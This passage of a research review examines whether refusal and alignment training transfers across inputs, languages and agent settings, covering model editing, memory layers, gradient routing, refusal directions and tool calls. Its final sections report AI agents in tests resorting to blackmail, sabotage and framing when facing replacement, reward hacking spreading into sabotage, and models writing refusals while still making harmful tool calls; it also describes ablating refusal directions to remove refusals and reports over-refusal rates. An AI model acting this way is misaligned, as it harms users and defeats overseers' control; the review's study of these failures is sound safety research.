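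Lookup errors also limited a version of WISE that keeps several copies and picks one for each question. After 3,000 corrections, it picked the right copy only about 60% of the time. Its average over the three scores was 0.73, compared with 0.82 when the researchers selected the right copy for it.

### Changing only the lookup

If poor lookup blocks transfer, a better lookup should restore it without changing the stored corrections. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran nearly this experiment in *Model Editing for LLMs4Code*, using GRACE on three models that write code. In one task, a model turns a short description into Python code. After a correction, CodeLlama produced exactly the desired code for 94% of the original descriptions but only 0.03% of reworded ones.

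The researchers compared distances between CodeLlama's representations of code descriptions. A description was often no closer to its rewording than to a similar description that required different code, so no single radius could include the rewordings and exclude the other descriptions.

They then changed the key from the last token's representation to the average of all the tokens' representations, passed through a small network. They had trained this network on pairs of descriptions to place rewordings close together and similar descriptions with different meanings far apart. The stored values worked as before. CodeLlama's success on reworded descriptions rose from 0.03% to 65%, and the other two models reached 61% and 58%. For CodeLlama, neither averaging the tokens nor training the network was enough on its own.

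The new lookup also caused interference. For each correction, Li and colleagues checked the five most similar descriptions that should have kept their old output. CodeLlama's output stayed the same in 93% of these cases with the original keys and 37% with the new keys. The side effects were therefore large on this task, although the paper describes them as minor.

On a second task, where the model describes code in words, the trade-off almost disappeared. A "rewording" in this task was the same code with some variables renamed. CodeLlama's success on these rose from 11% to 97%, while the share of unchanged outputs on similar code fell only from 92% to 91%. Code with renamed variables is probably much easier to recognize as the same case than a reworded description is.

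These results fit the worked example of a table behind a fixed encoder. The corrections transferred because every description passes through a separate network that had already learned from other examples what counts as a rewording. The choice of test also matters, because WISE's perfect score on unrelated questions comes from general trivia, which is easier to tell apart from the corrections than the near matches in the code test.

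### Training a few memory slots

GRACE and WISE add a memory store to an already trained model. In a model with memory layers, the store is part of the architecture, and the model learns during pretraining which slots to read. Lin and colleagues' sparse memory fine-tuning takes such a model and trains only the slots specific to the new material.

A batch of training text can read thousands of slots. Many of these serve general purposes, such as handling grammar, so changing them would affect a lot of other text. To find the specific ones, the method borrows a formula from document search that picks out words common in one document but rare elsewhere. The score for slot i is

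(share of the batch's reads that go to i) × log((B + 1) / (Bᵢ + 1))

where B is the number of background batches of ordinary text, here 1,000, and Bᵢ is how many of them read slot i. If two slots are equally popular in the new batch, but 999 background batches read one and only 9 read the other, the rarer slot scores about 4,600 times higher. Training changes the highest-scoring slots, typically 500 for a single fact, and freezes everything else. The other slots still contribute to the output.

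In their main test, Lin and colleagues taught a model of 1.3 billion parameters 1,000 trivia facts, one after another. Each batch contained paraphrases of a single statement, such as "A cat named Vienna appeared in the TV series Rising Damp." They then asked the model questions about the facts, such as the name of the cat in *Rising Damp*. To measure forgetting, they used NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions. The model's score on NaturalQuestions fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, by 71% with an adapter and by 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning, which learned the new facts at least as well as the other two methods.

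Part of the difference came from the training algorithm, since sparse fine-tuning used plain gradient descent and the other two methods did not. When all three used plain gradient descent, the adapter and full fine-tuning forgot less than before but also learned less. When all three used the algorithm originally used for the other two, sparse fine-tuning still forgot the least.

Answering a question about a fact learned as a statement is a modest form of transfer. In a second, similar test, the model trained on rewritten Wikipedia passages and then answered questions about them. Training again caused much less forgetting than the alternative methods did for the same amount of learning. Neither test required the model to combine a new fact with others or work out its consequences.

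The experiments also show overlap unusually directly, because training changed only the slots. Lin and colleagues counted the slots shared by all the paraphrases of a fact and the question about it, and typically found 100 to 500. Training far fewer was usually enough for the model to answer the question. One question about a swimmer's ban shared 477 slots with the paraphrases, but the model could answer it after only 25 were trained.

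Training every slot that a batch read did not teach the facts any better than training only the selected slots, and it caused more forgetting. For this kind of transfer, a small overlap was enough as long as it was in the right slots, and most of the additional overlap only increased forgetting.

### Less forgetting, but smaller gains

Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) reported less favourable results in a later replication, *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*. They added three memory layers to Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which has none built in. They first trained these layers on 50,000 chat responses, then trained selected slots on 60,000 multiple-choice questions from medical exams.

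| Method | Medical exam accuracy | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Trivia accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4% | 13.1 | 25.6% |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | 36.9% | 12.7 | 25.2% |
| Adapter | 39.0% | 15.5 | 19.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 18.9 | 16.3% |

Sparse fine-tuning raised the exam score by 2.5 percentage points, compared with 4.6 for the adapter and 5.4 for full fine-tuning, but it left the other abilities almost intact. When the researchers replaced parts of the original layers with memory instead of adding memory beside them, the exam gain shrank to about 1 point and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by about 26%.

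The smaller gain could mean that confined updates generalize less well to new exam questions, or that the model learned less from the training questions. The published scores do not distinguish between these explanations. The number of trainable parameters is not a simple explanation either, because each step changed at most 1.4 million memory values, fewer than the adapter's 9 million, but the whole run could change up to 44 million.

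Gupta and colleagues call the study a work in progress. It covers one small model and one subject, and it does not separate the effect of confined updates from that of the initial training on chat responses. Still, the exam is a broader target than a list of separate facts, which makes it more like alignment training in that respect. Confined updates might therefore also gain less when a developer trains a model to refuse all kinds of harmful requests.

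### Confined writing without confined effects

Memory slots restrict both what an example can change and which inputs use the change. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) restricts only what an example can change. The model processes each example and computes the loss normally, using all its parameters. Gradient routing then multiplies the gradients by a mask chosen for that example as they pass back through the network. A mask value of 1 leaves the gradient unchanged, while a 0 stops it, so the example does not change parameters that affect the loss only through that point.

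In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a model of 303 million parameters from scratch on educational web text. When the next token was "California", they let gradients through only one entry of the vectors that pass between layers 6 and 18. They trained on all other tokens normally.

They then ranked every token in the vocabulary by how strongly it was associated with that entry. "California" came first, followed by variants of the word and then by Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Florida, Arizona and Sacramento, although they had not masked gradients for any of the tokens ranked below "California". Adding a single number to the entry made the model write about California.

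The researchers call this effect absorption and suggest it happens in three stages. Training on the chosen data creates a feature in the chosen region that is useful for related data. Because the forward pass is unchanged, the feature also helps the model predict that related data. This reduces the errors on the related data, so training is less likely to build the same feature elsewhere. Updates confined to one region can therefore affect how the model handles other data, because every input can still use the features stored there.

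The token list alone is weak evidence. Words with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors in any language model, so Oregon might have ranked highly anyway. A test in a 700-million-parameter model is more convincing. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology terms to a small region, deleted the region and briefly retrained the model. Loss on virology texts, excluding those 20 terms, then rose by 0.171, compared with 0.032 on general text. The region had evidently also stored related knowledge.

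Another comparison suggests that the shared forward pass matters. The researchers trained small models on children's stories and labelled only some of the stories about forests. With gradient routing, deleting the chosen region damaged the model's predictions on forest stories in general. They also tried DEMix, which sends labelled forest stories through one module and all other stories through another. If any forest stories were unlabelled, deleting the forest module did not cause this damage, because the unlabelled stories had trained the other module. The two methods differ in other ways, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the forward pass.

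Absorption also differs from transfer to a held-out input. The California model trained on plenty of text about Oregon, and the story model trained on the unlabelled forest stories, so the related data helped shape the features it shared with the chosen data. If a Swahili request is missing from alignment training, the model could still process it using a feature learned from English refusals, but the request would not have helped shape that feature.

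The effect may also be less reliable in other settings. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the method to reinforcement learning, including reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. The paper describes its evidence for absorption as weak and reports that the method can fail to remove the hacking.

### From facts to refusal

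Most of these experiments taught models facts, exam answers or associations between words. Cloud and colleagues came closest to training a model to behave as intended, using a toy task in which an agent moved around a five-by-five grid containing a diamond and a ghost. They wanted the agent to seek the diamond, but only some episodes had oversight, meaning that the training signal showed which of the two it had reached. They used those episodes to assign the two behaviours to separate modules, then ran only the diamond module. With 5% oversight, the agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much. It also sought the diamond in situations without oversight, but it had trained in such situations too, so this was not a held-out test.

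Facts may be an easy case for confined updates. Every paraphrase about the cat in *Rising Damp* contains the show's name, and Lin and colleagues found that the important slots often lined up with names. Requests for help with different crimes in different languages may have no word in common, so to refuse them all, a model would have to read some of the same slots in response to the harm itself. Those slots might also respond to news reports and crime fiction, so a selection rule that favours rarely used slots could miss them.

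No published study appears to have trained refusal or honesty into memory layers. The closest is *SafeEvo* (2026), which looks for a small set of neurons that can produce refusals in a model that has not had alignment training, then fine-tunes only those neurons. But every input passes through those neurons, so the study does not test updates to parameters that unseen inputs rarely use.

Memory layers would be a reasonable place to try confining alignment training. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) transplanted weights in two families of models and traced most of the refusal behaviour to the feedforward layers, especially those at layers 8 to 11. Memory tables replace or supplement feedforward layers, and Lin and colleagues put theirs at layer 12 of 22. A direct test would be to train selected slots on English refusals with everything else frozen, then record how many of the changed slots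 the model reads for each harmful Swahili request and whether it refuses more often when that number is higher.

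## Refusal training tested in languages it left out

Held-out languages are a convenient test of whether refusal training generalizes, because translation changes nearly every word of a request but not what the user is asking for. Most researchers have run this test on dense models, so the results are also evidence about whether shared parameters are enough for transfer.

### English-only training against multilingual training

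*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) introduces RefusEU, a set of harmful requests in 12 European languages. Each request comes with a refusal and a harmful answer, so the set can be used for preference training. The requests cover 14 kinds of harm in ten styles, such as slang or role play. The researchers put related requests in different languages together in either the training data or the test data, so that a Slovenian test request would not have an English counterpart in training.

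The researchers started from two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, whose refusals other developers had already removed. They trained each model on one of four mixes of languages and tested it on 1,400 harmful requests per language. The table gives the average harmful-response rates. The low-resource languages here are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

| Training data | Examples | 8B, all languages | 8B, low-resource | 70B, all languages | 70B, low-resource |
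|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusals removed) | 0 | 59.4% | 59.0% | 67.9% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 2.5% | 3.3% | 5.1% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.2% | 3.9% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.1% | 2.9% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| All 12, balanced | 34,668 | 3.5% | 6.0% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Original model, refusals intact | – | 10.3% | 18.5% | 3.0% | 4.4% |

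Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English-only training does not ensure safety in other languages. The 70B model's results support this conclusion. After English-only training, the model still answered 19.8% of harmful requests in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak, compared with 1.5% and 0.7% after balanced training.

The 8B model's results do not support them. After English-only training, its average rate was lower than after balanced training, and its highest rate in any language was 6.2%, in Latvian. According to the paper's text, balanced training produced the lowest rates in both models, but the paper's figures show this only for the larger one.

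The Slovenian failure was only partial. The 70B model answered 73.3% of harmful Slovenian requests before the English training, so the training removed almost three quarters of its harmful answers in a language that the data did not contain. The averages hardly change when English is excluded. Across the other 11 languages, the rate of harmful answers fell from 58.0% to 2.7% in the 8B model and from 66.7% to 5.6% in the 70B model. Training that left out English also lowered the rate in English, from 74.7% to 2.5% in the 8B model and from 81.1% to 2.4% in the 70B model. English-only training therefore does not guarantee refusal in other languages, but most of its effect carried over to them.

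The comparison with balanced training is confounded because the balanced set was 12 times larger than the English one. The 70B model may have done better in Slovenian because it saw Slovenian examples, or because it saw more examples overall. To find out, researchers would have to train on 2,889 examples spread over the 12 languages, or on 34,668 in English.

### The same number of examples in different languages

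Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the 8B model on each language separately, which holds the number of examples constant. The table shows some of these runs, and its last column is an average of the published figures. Before training, the model answered about 60% of harmful requests.

| Training language | Harmful-response rate in that language | Average in the other 11 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9% | 2.7% |
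| French | 1.1% | 3.7% |
| German | 1.2% | 6.2% |
| Polish | 3.4% | 8.6% |
| Slovenian | 1.6% | 11.6% |
| Lithuanian | 5.0% | 16.0% |
| Latvian | 8.1% | 22.0% |

These runs used the same dense architecture, so the amount of parameter sharing cannot explain why English training transferred so much better than Latvian training. The model learned less from the Latvian examples, as its rate in Latvian shows, which explains part of the gap. But weaker learning does not explain why Slovenian training left four times as many harmful answers in other languages as English training did, since the model learned to refuse almost as well in Slovenian as in English.

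The researchers report better transfer between related languages. Training on Slovak brought the rate in Czech down to 4.6%, slightly below the 5.0% in Slovak itself, and training on Portuguese brought the rate in Spanish down to 2.1%. Lithuanian and Latvian are also closely related, but training on either left the other at 14% to 18%. A close relationship between languages evidently does not help much if the model handles both poorly.

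After English-only training, the 8B model unexpectedly often replied in English to requests in other languages. Its share of replies in the user's own language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The 70B model almost always kept to the user's language. A refusal in English still counts as a refusal, but it is easier to produce because it resembles the sentences the model was trained on. This may be why the smaller model did better in Slovenian than the larger one.

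### Learning to refuse or recovering old refusals

Both Llama models had learned to refuse before someone removed the behaviour, so the new training may have restored an old ability instead of teaching a new one. The original developers' training could have prepared the models to refuse in every language, and a small amount of English training might then be enough to bring all the refusals back. If so, the experiment provides little evidence of how far English refusals spread in a model that has never refused in Slovenian.

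Restoring the original refusals does not fully explain the results for the 8B model. The original model answered 33.7% of harmful requests in Slovenian and 34.6% in Latvian. After its refusals were removed and it was retrained only in English, it answered 2.1% and 6.2%, so it was safer in both languages than the original. This comparison is imperfect because Krasnodębska and colleagues used a model whose refusals others had already removed, and that model may differ from the original in other ways. The 70B model still answered 19.8% of harmful requests in Slovenian after English-only retraining, compared with 7.4% for the original, so retraining did not fully restore its refusals.

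A cleaner test would start with a model that has only been pretrained. Li, Yong and Bach (2024) did this in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, though they studied toxic text rather than refusal. They used 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation, and trained models to prefer the non-toxic one. They then gave the models toxic prompts in 17 languages and sampled 25 continuations of each. In mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, the chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. In five other models, it started between 46% and 64% and fell to between 6% and 23%.

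The drop was smaller in the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which the researchers trained through adapters. They suspect the adapters had too few trainable parameters. All the models also became somewhat less fluent.

Avoiding toxic text probably transfers more easily than refusal. The model only has to stay away from certain ideas and words when it continues a passage, whereas to refuse, it must judge what a user wants and decline some requests but not others. Li and colleagues contrast their result with earlier studies in which refusal transferred poorly.

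Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested refusal on a larger scale. They took harmful English prompts, replaced the harmful phrases with blanks, translated the templates and filled the blanks with either harmful or harmless phrases, so that each harmful request had a harmless counterpart with nearly the same wording. They trained models in 44 languages and tested them in 60 on requests from a separate source. The models improved almost as much in the languages left out of training as in the ones included.

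That is strong evidence of transfer, though with 44 training languages, an unseen language is likely to have a close relative among them. One of the models, Apertus-8B, started from its pretrained version, so it had no refusals to recover. The table shows results averaged over all 60 test languages.

| Model | Harmful responses: before | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Over-refusal: before | After fine-tuning | After preference training |
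|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B, pretrained only | 14.2% | 3.3% | 1.5% | 1.6% | 13.5% | 7.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B, instruction-tuned | 21.5% | 4.3% | 2.9% | 2.7% | 28.4% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 15.9% | 1.7% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 14.1% | 5.3% |

Refusal also spread to the harmless twins, as it did to the harmless security question in the worked example. Preference training reversed much of this, but the Olmo model still refused about a fifth of the harmless requests. The true figure may be lower, since human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels. The main RefusEU results don't include an over-refusal rate, so the models with low harmful-response rates could also be somewhat overcautious, although their general-knowledge scores barely changed.

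### Neurons that several languages use

Li and colleagues examined mGPT's feedforward neurons to find out why English training reduced toxicity in other languages. Each neuron has incoming weights, which determine how strongly it responds to a token's representation, and outgoing weights, which it adds to that representation in proportion to its response. The researchers trained a simple classifier on toxic English comments and used it to pick the 100 neurons whose outgoing weights pointed most clearly towards toxicity. Of these, 36 were active when the model continued toxic English prompts.

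These 36 neurons, out of 196,608, work across many languages. One of them raised the probability of words for "sex" in English, Spanish, Russian and several other languages. The neurons also responded to toxic prompts in most of the 17 languages, and after English training they responded less in all of them. When the researchers turned down the 36 neurons without doing the English training, average toxicity across the languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1.

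The experiment shows that suppressing these neurons is enough to reduce toxicity in many languages and that English training suppresses them, but the training may also work in other ways. Researchers could test this by holding the 36 neurons' activity at its original level after training and checking whether toxicity returned in Korean or Spanish.

After English training, toxicity fell more in some languages than in others. Li and colleagues measured how often they could find a sentence's English translation by looking for the most similar representation in the model. The more often this worked for a language, the more toxicity fell in that language, with a correlation of 0.73. Toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, which also had the least pretraining text of the languages tested.

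Two languages can share parameters without both using them, because every input to a dense model reaches each neuron but may not activate it. Suppose a harmful English request gives a dot product of 4 with a neuron's incoming weights, and the same request in Yoruba gives −1. The neuron then applies a function that leaves positive numbers nearly unchanged and turns negative ones into something close to zero. It adds about four times its outgoing weights to the representation for the English request, and almost nothing for the Yoruba request. Training in English can therefore change those outgoing weights completely while hardly changing the Yoruba answer. If the Yoruba request gave 0.4 instead of −1, the change would affect it about a tenth as much as the English request.

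### Disabling the shared part

*Who Bridges Safety?* extends this kind of analysis to refusal. It identifies "safety pathways", chains of neurons in successive layers that contribute to refusals, in English and nine other languages. Both models tested were safer to begin with in the languages whose pathways overlapped more with the English ones.

That correlation does not show that the overlap makes the model safer in a given language. A language with plenty of pretraining text may have better representations, more overlap with English and more safety examples of its own, and any of these could be why the model refuses.

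The researchers therefore disabled the pathways that each language shares with English and compared the effect with disabling the same number of randomly chosen pathways. The table shows harmful-response rates on translated requests, averaged over languages other than English.

| Model | Unchanged | Random pathways disabled | Shared pathways disabled | All of the language's pathways disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
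| Qwen3-8B | 32.5% | 32.3% | 91.7% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.4% | 31.2% | 52.7% | 60.3% |

In Qwen, refusal in other languages almost disappeared without the shared pathways. The effect was much smaller in Llama, and on a second set of requests the Llama rate rose only from 43.9% to 53.7%. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026), an earlier study of individual neurons, likewise found that disabling neurons that a language shares with English greatly increased harmful responses.

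The size of these effects is hard to interpret. Disabling the shared pathways did more harm in Qwen than disabling the language's full set, which includes them. The random pathways are also a fairly weak control, because many of them may do little during a refusal. A stricter control would use neurons that are just as active but do not contribute to refusing.

Disabling a component shows whether a finished model depends on it. Refusals in Korean or Swahili depend on neurons that English refusals also use, but the test does not show how training produced this overlap. Qwen's developers may have trained it on refusals in many languages, which could all have shaped the same neurons. The test would then give the same result even if refusal had never transferred from English.

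*Who Bridges Safety?* tests transfer more directly, by leaving a language out of the safety training data. The training used data in English and several other languages, and updated only the parameters linked to the English safety pathways, less than 1% of the model. Averaged over five left-out languages, Gemma-2-9B's harmful-response rate fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. It fell from 13.7% to 2.9% in Nepali, but only from 13.0% to 7.3% in Bengali.

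Training on English data alone cut the same model's average rate on a slightly different set of languages from 12.3% to 3.9%, and adding the other languages brought it to 2.3%. English-only training cut Qwen3-8B's rate from 22.8% to 5.9% on one set of requests, but on another the rate rose from 15.2% to 23.4%. Qwen's starting rates vary a good deal between the paper's experiments, so the increase may not be real.

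The choice of parameters mattered much more in Qwen than in Llama-3.1-8B. With data in many languages, training the safety pathways reduced Qwen's rate from 28.1% to 8.3%, while training an equal number of random pathways reduced it only to 26.9%. Llama's rate fell from 31.9% to 5.0% with the safety pathways and to 9.0% with random ones. Since training random pathways produced most of the improvement in Llama, the safety pathways cannot be the only route by which training produces refusals.

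The paper's theoretical analysis applies the dot-product formula for a gradient step to these pathways and also finds that overlap alone is not enough.

### Refusal directions

Other research examines the model's internal activity instead of its parameters. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) introduced the method that Krasnodębska and colleagues used for their starting models. The method subtracts the average representation of a set of harmless requests from the average representation of a set of harmful ones. The resulting vector is called the refusal direction.

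Researchers can then remove the direction by subtracting, from every representation, the part that lies along it. If the model stops refusing, its refusals depended on that direction. Researchers can also add the direction by pushing representations further along it. If the model starts refusing, the direction is sufficient to cause refusal. In the original experiments, models answered most harmful requests without the direction and refused harmless ones when researchers added it.

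*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) repeated these interventions in 14 languages, using 572 harmful English requests and their translations. Before any intervention, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of the requests in English, 3.5% in German, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Llama-3.1-8B is a dense model, so this gap is a counterexample to the claim that shared parameters are always enough for alignment training to generalize.

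Removing the English refusal direction still made the models comply with many more requests in every language. Directions taken from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well. Wang and colleagues also found that the directions from different languages were roughly parallel and concluded that refusal is largely independent of language.

The researchers attribute the models' remaining failures in some languages to how poorly the models separate harmful requests from harmless ones in those languages. On a standard measure of separation, with a maximum of 1, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.50 in English, 0.22 in German and 0.32 in Yoruba. The drop from English fits their explanation, but the model refuses reliably in German and hardly at all in Yoruba, even though Yoruba has the higher score. This measure therefore cannot explain the differences among the languages other than English. The researchers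 suggest that the Yoruba score is misleadingly high because the harmful requests form a tight cluster that still lies close to the harmless ones.

Adding the English direction provides better evidence that the model has a mechanism for refusing that some requests don't trigger. It reduced Gemma-2-9B's compliance in Yoruba from 58% to 28%, so the later layers could evidently produce refusals to many Yoruba requests that hadn't triggered one on their own. The test doesn't show that the model can tell harmful Yoruba requests from harmless ones, since adding the direction also makes models refuse harmless requests.

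### Where the direction does not transfer

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) extended the work to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5-14B. The table shows how often the model complied with harmful requests after Ivanova removed a refusal direction taken from each language.

| Direction removed | English requests | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
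|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

Compliance rates in Bashkir and Tajik start so high that they have little room to rise, so Ivanova divides each increase by the largest increase possible. Removing the English direction raised compliance in Tajik by only 7 percentage points, but that was 89% of the 8 points available. By this measure, removing the English direction has a substantial effect in all four languages, and removing the Belarusian direction does in all but Bashkir, where the effect is slight. Removing the Bashkir or Tajik direction has no such effect in either of those two languages.

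Ivanova concludes that directions from languages in which the model rarely refuses do not reliably affect refusal in any language. The table only partly supports this. Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance from 4.9% to 33.2% in English and from 24.7% to 71.9% in Belarusian, increases far too large to be noise. The Tajik direction seems to contain part of the refusal signal, mixed with a lot of unrelated material.

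The asymmetry may reflect the measurement more than the model. The method finds a refusal direction by comparing requests that normally trigger refusal with others that do not. The model complies with 92% of harmful requests in Tajik, so their average representation contains little refusal signal. Ivanova also used the thirtieth layer for every language. The Bashkir signal matched the English one best at around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik signal at around layers 20 to 25, so a direction from another layer might have transferred better. The study covers one model and relies on machine translations that no native speaker checked.

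Adding the English direction again produced refusals, but not in every case. Compliance fell from about 25% to 1% in Belarusian, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The missing signal explains roughly half of the Bashkir and Tajik failures. In the rest, the model still complied with the signal added, so either a later step also failed or the added signal was too weak.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured the signal itself in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For each language they subtracted the average representation of harmless requests from that of harmful ones, giving a vector r. They then calculated how much of the English vector it contained:

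retained signal = (r_English · r) / (r_English · r_English) × 100%

A language scores 100% if its vector equals the English one and zero if the two are at right angles. In Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, every score was below 10% except Swahili's in Llama, which was 27%, and many were negative. Swahili scored −7% in Mistral, so the language alone does not explain the weakness.

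Oppong and colleagues argue against the idea that the models lack a signal because they do not understand the requests. Part of their evidence is that literal translations and culturally adapted versions of the requests produced very similar vectors, with a cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.996. They take this as a sign that the models encode the meaning but do not connect it to refusal. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the comparison is between two versions in the same language rather than between a translation and its English original. The researchers also subtracted the same average for harmless requests from both versions, which makes the vectors more alike.

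A better argument is that Mistral answered one harmful Swahili request in fluent, coherent Swahili, so it apparently understood the request but did not refuse. But many of the other outputs were repetitive or garbled, especially in Twi and Amharic, so poor comprehension probably explains some of the missing signal.

The retained signal also does not predict which languages get more refusals. Averaged over the models, the probability of a standard refusal phrase was 3.6% for literal Hausa requests and about 0.2% in each of the other three languages, even though Hausa retained almost none of the English signal. Stock phrases are a crude measure of refusal, and Oppong and colleagues call their evidence correlational. They did not add or remove the English direction, so they showed that the signal is weak but not that its weakness causes the failures.

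### Why a language might not engage the shared machinery

*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) distinguishes two possible causes of the gaps between languages. A model may not recognize that a request is harmful because it had too little pretraining text in that language, or it may recognize the harm and still not refuse because it had too few safety examples in the language. The study did not test either explanation. Doing so would require knowing how much text in each language went into each stage of training.

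The two causes call for different remedies. Mistral's fluent Swahili answer seems to come from a lack of safety training, and a modest number of Swahili refusals might correct it. mGPT's weak transfer to Hindi and Korean probably comes from a lack of pretraining. If so, more English safety data would help little until the model represents those languages better. In mixture-of-experts models, transfer could also fail because a router can send the training language and the omitted language to different experts.

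## Harmlessness training tested on agents and new formats

A model that can use tools can cause harm in more ways than one that only chats. It can fetch a page, send an email or change a file, and a written refusal does not undo these actions. Most harmlessness training is done in chat, so researchers have tested whether its effects carry over to agents and, less often, to requests in other formats.

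### From written refusals to tool calls

In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) ran a direct held-out test on seven dense models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. They gave each model a web tool and 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a relevant page, and recorded whether the model called the tool to fetch the page. They then fine-tuned the models on 80 other harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 harmless requests paired with ordinary answers. The training data contained no tool calls. Three of the seven models gave a clear result.

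| Model | Harmful requests that led to a tool call before training | Reduction after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3% | 19.6 points |
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.5% | 54.8 points |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9% | 61.5 points |

These models still called the tool for 95% to 99% of harmless requests, so they had not stopped using it altogether. The results for the other four models were harder to interpret. Llama-3.2-3B made fewer harmful calls, but the share of harmless requests for which it called the tool also fell, to 81%. Two others stopped calling the tool on harmless requests, and the fourth produced repeated fragments of tool calls. Nawal and colleagues trained each model only once and describe the experiment as a pilot.

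Hermes-3 is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1, so it has the same architecture as Llama-3.1-8B. The same refusal training reduced harmful calls almost three times as much in Hermes-3 as in Llama-3.1-8B. The amount of parameter sharing cannot explain this gap, though chance may explain part of it.

One possible explanation is that the models differed in how closely they already connected written refusals with tool calls. Nawal and colleagues estimated a refusal direction without the tool present, then pushed the original models' representations along it. Compared with a random push, this reduced harmful calls by 6 points in Llama-3.1-8B, 33 in Hermes-3 and 71 in Mistral-Nemo, the same order as in the training experiment. In Qwen2.5-7B, it increased them by 12 points. The researchers chose the strength of the push separately for each model, so these numbers are only roughly comparable.

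A model that makes few tool calls can still respond harmfully. Before refusal training, Mistral-7B called the tool for only 8% of harmful requests, but 64.5% of its responses without a call were harmful. Models can also write a refusal and make a harmful call in the same turn, as happened in about a third of harmful calls across the seven models.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) reports a similar split in tests with 2,304 prompts. In some cases, models made unsafe tool calls for 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. The internal refusal signal was weaker during tool use in four of the five models, and a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call. Restoring the signal reversed only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the models, much as adding the English refusal direction only partly restored refusals in Bashkir and Tajik.

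### When nobody asks for the harm

An agent can also do harm that no user requested. In the agentic misalignment tests that Anthropic introduced in 2025, a model typically works as an email agent at a fictional company and learns that the company may replace it. It can then try to prevent this through blackmail or another harmful act.

Claude 4 models sometimes took that chance, even though their safety training had been enough for chat. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to gaps in the training. It argues that without relevant examples, the model falls back on expectations about AI systems that it learned in pretraining, including from science fiction. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI was not named Claude. This fits the explanation, because safety training would have linked good behaviour to the Claude character,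 but the model also misbehaved fairly often under its own name.

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found a sharper divide between chat and agent tasks in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. A model they trained on coding tasks learned to cheat and began to misbehave in other ways, including sabotage. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts then made it behave well in chat tests, but it still misbehaved as an agent. More varied safety training was effective.

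Anthropic had made substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) still found other agent failures in simulated tests of models from six developers.

### Near copies of the test, ethical reasoning and advice

Kutasov and colleagues compared several ways of fixing the failures in Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often the model misbehaved in three scenarios, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

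Their first dataset consisted of scenarios much like the tests. Each gave the AI a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and the researchers kept only responses in which the AI did not take that option. They then added instructions to such scenarios, for example to be transparent and respect society's norms, generated new responses, and deleted the instructions before training. In these responses, the AI made the same choice but was more likely to discuss the ethics.

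In a third dataset, users asked for advice about ethical dilemmas they faced. The AI had no tools and no dilemma of its own. Claude wrote each response and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes the character and values Claude should have.

| Training data | Amount | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Near copies of the test, good choices only | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
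| Near copies, with ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| Near copies, with ethical reasoning | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewriting | – | 19% |

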